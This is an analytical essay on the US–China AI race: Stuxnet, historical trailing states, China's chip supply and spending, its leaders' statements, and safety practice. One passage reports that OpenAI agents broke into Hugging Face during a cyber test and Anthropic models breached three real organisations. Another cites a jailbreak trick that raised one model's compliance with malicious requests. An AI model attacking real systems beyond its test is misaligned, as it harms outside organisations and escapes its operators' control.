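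Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Estimates of its effect range from years of delay to a benefit for Iran:

| Source of the estimate | Effect on Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA | Delay of two to three years |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Delayed work at Natanz in 2010, but not the growth of the uranium stockpile |
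| Jon Lindsay, University of Toronto | At best a temporary slowdown in enrichment |
| Ivanka Barzashka, King's College London | Evidence inconclusive; possibly a net benefit to Iran |

Hayden's figure appears in *Strategic Cyber Effects*, the institute's figure in the Iran Times, and Lindsay's figure in an article by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed.

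The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The attack therefore did not halt enrichment completely, though the stockpile might have grown faster without it. The institute also found that the stockpile kept growing on schedule, which is hard to reconcile with Hayden's estimate unless he meant a delay in some other part of the programme.

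The institute also found that the Iranians probably did not know at first why their centrifuges were breaking. They shut down many of the machines for months, which probably limited the damage. Similar confusion might help a saboteur of an AI project, since engineers who blame their own code for a failed training run may lose weeks looking for the fault. But a delay of a few months is much shorter than Hayden's estimate, and it would help only a trailing state that was already close behind.

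### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often a trailing state gambles or attacks. Historians write much more about gambles that lost wars and spies who passed on atomic bomb secrets than about governments that fell behind and accepted it. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann looked for cases in which states bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities, and found such attacks relatively rare.

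Germany's decisions are the best evidence in this section that losing states gamble, but Germany was already at war. Its leaders had lost huge numbers of soldiers, and defeat threatened the monarchy they served. A government that trails in a peacetime AI race can more easily wait, negotiate or change course. Its position would be more like Germany's if it expected the leading state to gain a decisive advantage within months.

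Germany also had nothing useful to copy, because it was short of food, men and time, which no stolen design could supply. The Soviet Union could copy in both of its contests and did, partly because copying was less risky than relying on an untested design. These cases fit the idea that a trailing state's choice depends on what else it can do, but four decisions by two governments are too few to establish it.

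Copying is also easier now. The Soviet Union needed a spy inside the American bomb project, and its engineers spent years turning IBM's designs into working computers. A Chinese company can distil an American model over the internet within weeks. A trailing AI state may therefore choose to copy more often than the historical cases suggest. Those cases also suggest that a government able to copy may still run a dangerous project, as the Soviet Union did with its plutonium plant.

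## What China has done so far

China's government has published nothing about AI comparable to the 1916 memorandum in which a German admiral argued for a gamble, so outsiders have to infer its view from budgets, policies and public statements. These suggest that it knows its companies are behind but does not think it is about to lose. It puts most of its effort into using AI throughout the economy and making chips at home, though some Chinese companies also want to build general AI.

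### The gap in chips and money

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. China's total included about 2.7 million foreign chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million made by Huawei. CSIS counted chips regardless of speed, which understates the gap because American chips are faster on average. It also left out smuggled chips, which narrow the gap.

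Newer estimates measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI, so China had about a tenth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. All these figures are rough, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses how widely estimates for China vary.

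The difference in new production is much larger. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, while Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 percent as much. But other Chinese companies also make chips, and many Chinese companies have rented American chips in foreign data centres. One analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* estimates that these data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Under the American rule of 16 November 2026, large data centres need a licence to sell substantial computing power to Chinese customers.

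Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Chan told Congress in April (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026) that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Chinese spending has since risen quickly. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending reached $12.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times what it was a year earlier and more than the company's net profit. Alibaba's rose 60 percent to $7.5 billion. At that rate, the two companies would spend about $79 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what the four American companies planned.

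Chinese companies would apparently spend far more on chips if they could get them, so their low spending does not necessarily mean low ambition. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* reports that they have ordered about 6 million chips of a single Nvidia model, worth about $70 billion, but expect to receive only some tens of thousands within four months.

### How Chinese leaders judge the gap

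At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, said the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in that time.

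By June, Tang sounded more confident. Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2, and Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current American frontier by early 2027. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Tang replied that it "won't take that long". His reply is consistent with his warning in January, because even if China matched the models that American companies had released, it would still be behind any they had kept to themselves.

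Public tests may overstate Chinese progress. The same article reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Rankings also change fast. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A government that follows such rankings could change its mind several times a year about whether it is losing.

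After the American chip rule in November, Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said it "sets everyone back in China" and that training the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer. Tencent still expected to run its existing models on Chinese chips. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's own chips could already train very large models and that production would increase in 2027 or 2028. A scholar who advises the government told The Straits Times that the restrictions gave China "a window period to grow ourselves".

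Chips that arrive in 2028 would do little to reassure people who expected the race to end within a year or two. But Lau and Wu were speaking to investors and had reason to sound calm.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the Communist Party's commission on science and technology, according to CSIS. UDN's *美中AI競爭加劇 丁薛祥：哪裡卡脖子就突破哪* reports that in the week of the chip rule, he said China should make breakthroughs wherever it was being "choked". He was talking about technology in general, on a tour that included a pig-breeding laboratory and a copper company.

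Xi Jinping mostly presents AI as a matter of fairness between countries. At a conference in July, he said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets his appearance there as a sign that AI had become a central part of China's geopolitical strategy. In November, days after Washington announced the chip rule, he called for deeper cooperation on AI, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. These statements could come from a government that fears defeat and wants to avoid being shut out, or from one that wants foreign customers.

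### Spreading AI or racing to general AI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and services and are not trying to achieve AGI. He said the government's AI+ initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education, research and public administration. Robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

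Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, compares the two countries to hunters in a stag hunt, a game in which two players can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China catches hares by putting good-enough AI to work. If he is right, China loses fairly little by being second at the frontier. But the comparison assumes that a lone hunter can't catch the stag, so it would not reassure a government that feared the United States would build superintelligence alone.

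The government's treatment of Nvidia chips is better evidence that it expects a long contest. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200 chips from Hong Kong. An H200 is at least as fast as an H100, so the shipment would have equalled nearly a third of the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. A government that thought the next year would decide the contest would probably have accepted the chips. Beijing may have reasoned that depending on American chips, which Washington could cut off, was more dangerous than having fewer chips. That reasoning also makes more sense if the contest will last for years.

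There is also evidence that China's aims are more ambitious. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls.

CSIS argued that each country's total number of chips matters less than whether China can concentrate enough of them for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American clusters at the time, and might keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected this to become much harder by 2030, when training one leading model could take millions of chips. It also predicted that China would hide its progress, for example by placing data centres at aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand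 out. The United States might then discover a breakthrough one or two years late.

CSIS reached these conclusions by asking what a sensible Chinese planner would do, so they are not evidence that China is doing it. The chip programme doesn't settle whether it is, because a country that wants AI in every factory also needs many chips.

How companies use their chips reveals more about the government's priorities. Lin said Alibaba used the vast majority of its computing power to meet daily demand, while OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research. Tencent says its cloud business mainly runs finished models. Companies also still compete for chips. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times expects fierce competition for domestic supplies, in which start-ups such as Moonshot may have to rent chips from their rivals. A government determined to win a race to AGI would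 probably have pooled those chips. Graylin adds that before January 2025 the government had little idea what DeepSeek was achieving.

The two readings are compatible. Most likely, several companies are trying to build the most capable AI they can, and the government supports them but gives priority to adoption and to independence from foreign suppliers.

### Safety practice in China and the United States

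If Chinese companies were racing recklessly, they would be cutting tests or safeguards to go faster. They do publish less about safety than American companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of a longer American lead, says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

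Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was much less likely than leading American models to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic competes with these companies, but Chan, who thinks export controls have been oversold, also reports that Chinese models lag in basic safety features.

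These results do not establish that Chinese companies cut safety to catch up. A company may run tests without publishing them, and weak safeguards may result from a small budget. The results also concern misuse by customers, so they provide little evidence about whether a company could keep control of a much more capable system.

Chinese rules are stricter than American ones in some respects. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says the government reviews models before public release. President Trump told an international summit in November that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. The safety benefit of the Chinese reviews depends on what the reviewers look for. A check for forbidden political content would not reveal that a model could help someone make a weapon. A review before public release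 would also come too late to prevent an accident inside the laboratory.

Chinese officials have warned publicly that AI threatens security and governance, according to The Korea Times. But Zhipu's founder, Tang, argued in July that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*), although anyone can remove the safeguards from an openly released model.

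It is unclear whether Chinese companies became less careful as chip controls tightened. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek released R1, so these tests cannot show how careful companies were before the controls. The few known changes in 2026 were toward more caution. Tencent and Moonshot, for example, reduced the offensive cyber skills of their newest models before release. The November rule is too recent to have visibly affected safety. A company short of chips could take longer to train a model, as Tencent says it will with its next one, but it could also save chips by running fewer tests.

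The leaders had serious incidents of their own in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios.

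The number of known incidents cannot show which country is more careful, because a Chinese company might not have disclosed a similar accident. But the American incidents suggest that the leading country can be reckless too. The most capable systems are American, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from the most capable system.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation by Chinese companies, and American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the first scenario, because its Chinese competitors would be short of chips and would sell little outside a small group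 of autocracies.

Its main safety argument is that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, since in it a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken.

Anthropic says much less about how China would respond to falling further behind. It expects America's advantage to deter aggression and give the US leverage to win China's cooperation on AI governance. It does not discuss whether a growing gap might make a government desperate.

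The first scenario would create some of the conditions for desperation. Chinese companies would lose most of their foreign markets, which would make second place worth less. Better defences would also block theft and copying, and in the worked comparison, losing those options pushed a fairly desperate state towards recklessness.

A longer lead could also discourage reckless racing, because a state two years behind might see no realistic chance of winning. With fewer chips, it could also do less with a reckless project. But neither a longer lead nor a chip shortage would do much to prevent sabotage, which depends little on a state's own AI. Anthropic's expectation of deterrence is therefore plausible if China can accept being behind, but less plausible if China believes the lead will become permanent.

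The paper could send Beijing a mixed message. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race is misleading because there is no finish line, but it also writes of a chance to "lock in" the American lead and describes that lead as self-reinforcing. Chinese officials might conclude that they have only a short time to act. Washington would make better use of the leverage Anthropic hopes for if it offered China a secure share of the benefits, as Tan recommends.

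Graylin doubts that the United States could keep such a lead. He says the gap shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Most estimates of the current gap are higher than his, but his general objection is reasonable. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the controls were leaky and that Chinese companies kept up partly through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. The November rule addresses the rented chips, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a partial test of that explanation.

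### If defeat looked near

China's conduct so far is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought it was about to lose. A government that would accept second place and one that would gamble when close to defeat both have little reason to gamble while they expect a long contest. Suppose the first kind would show restraint today with a probability of 95 percent, and the second 85 percent. An observer who thought the two equally likely before seeing restraint should raise the probability that China is the first kind from 50 to only about 53 percent.

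The government's view of the contest could change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was good at finding software flaws. One Chinese security analyst wrote in response that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Convincing evidence that an American laboratory had automated AI research would be a much greater shock.

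By then China could also put more computing power into a crash programme, using the domestic chips and data centres it is building to spread AI through the economy. A government that wanted AI mainly for its factories in 2026 could therefore make a serious attempt at superintelligence in 2028 without having planned to.

Outsiders might notice such a change if the government reversed some of its present choices, for example by accepting every Nvidia chip it could get or ordering companies to hand their chips to a single project. They would have more trouble telling whether that project was skipping safety tests, because a government could stop those tests without buying chips, building data centres or announcing a new policy.
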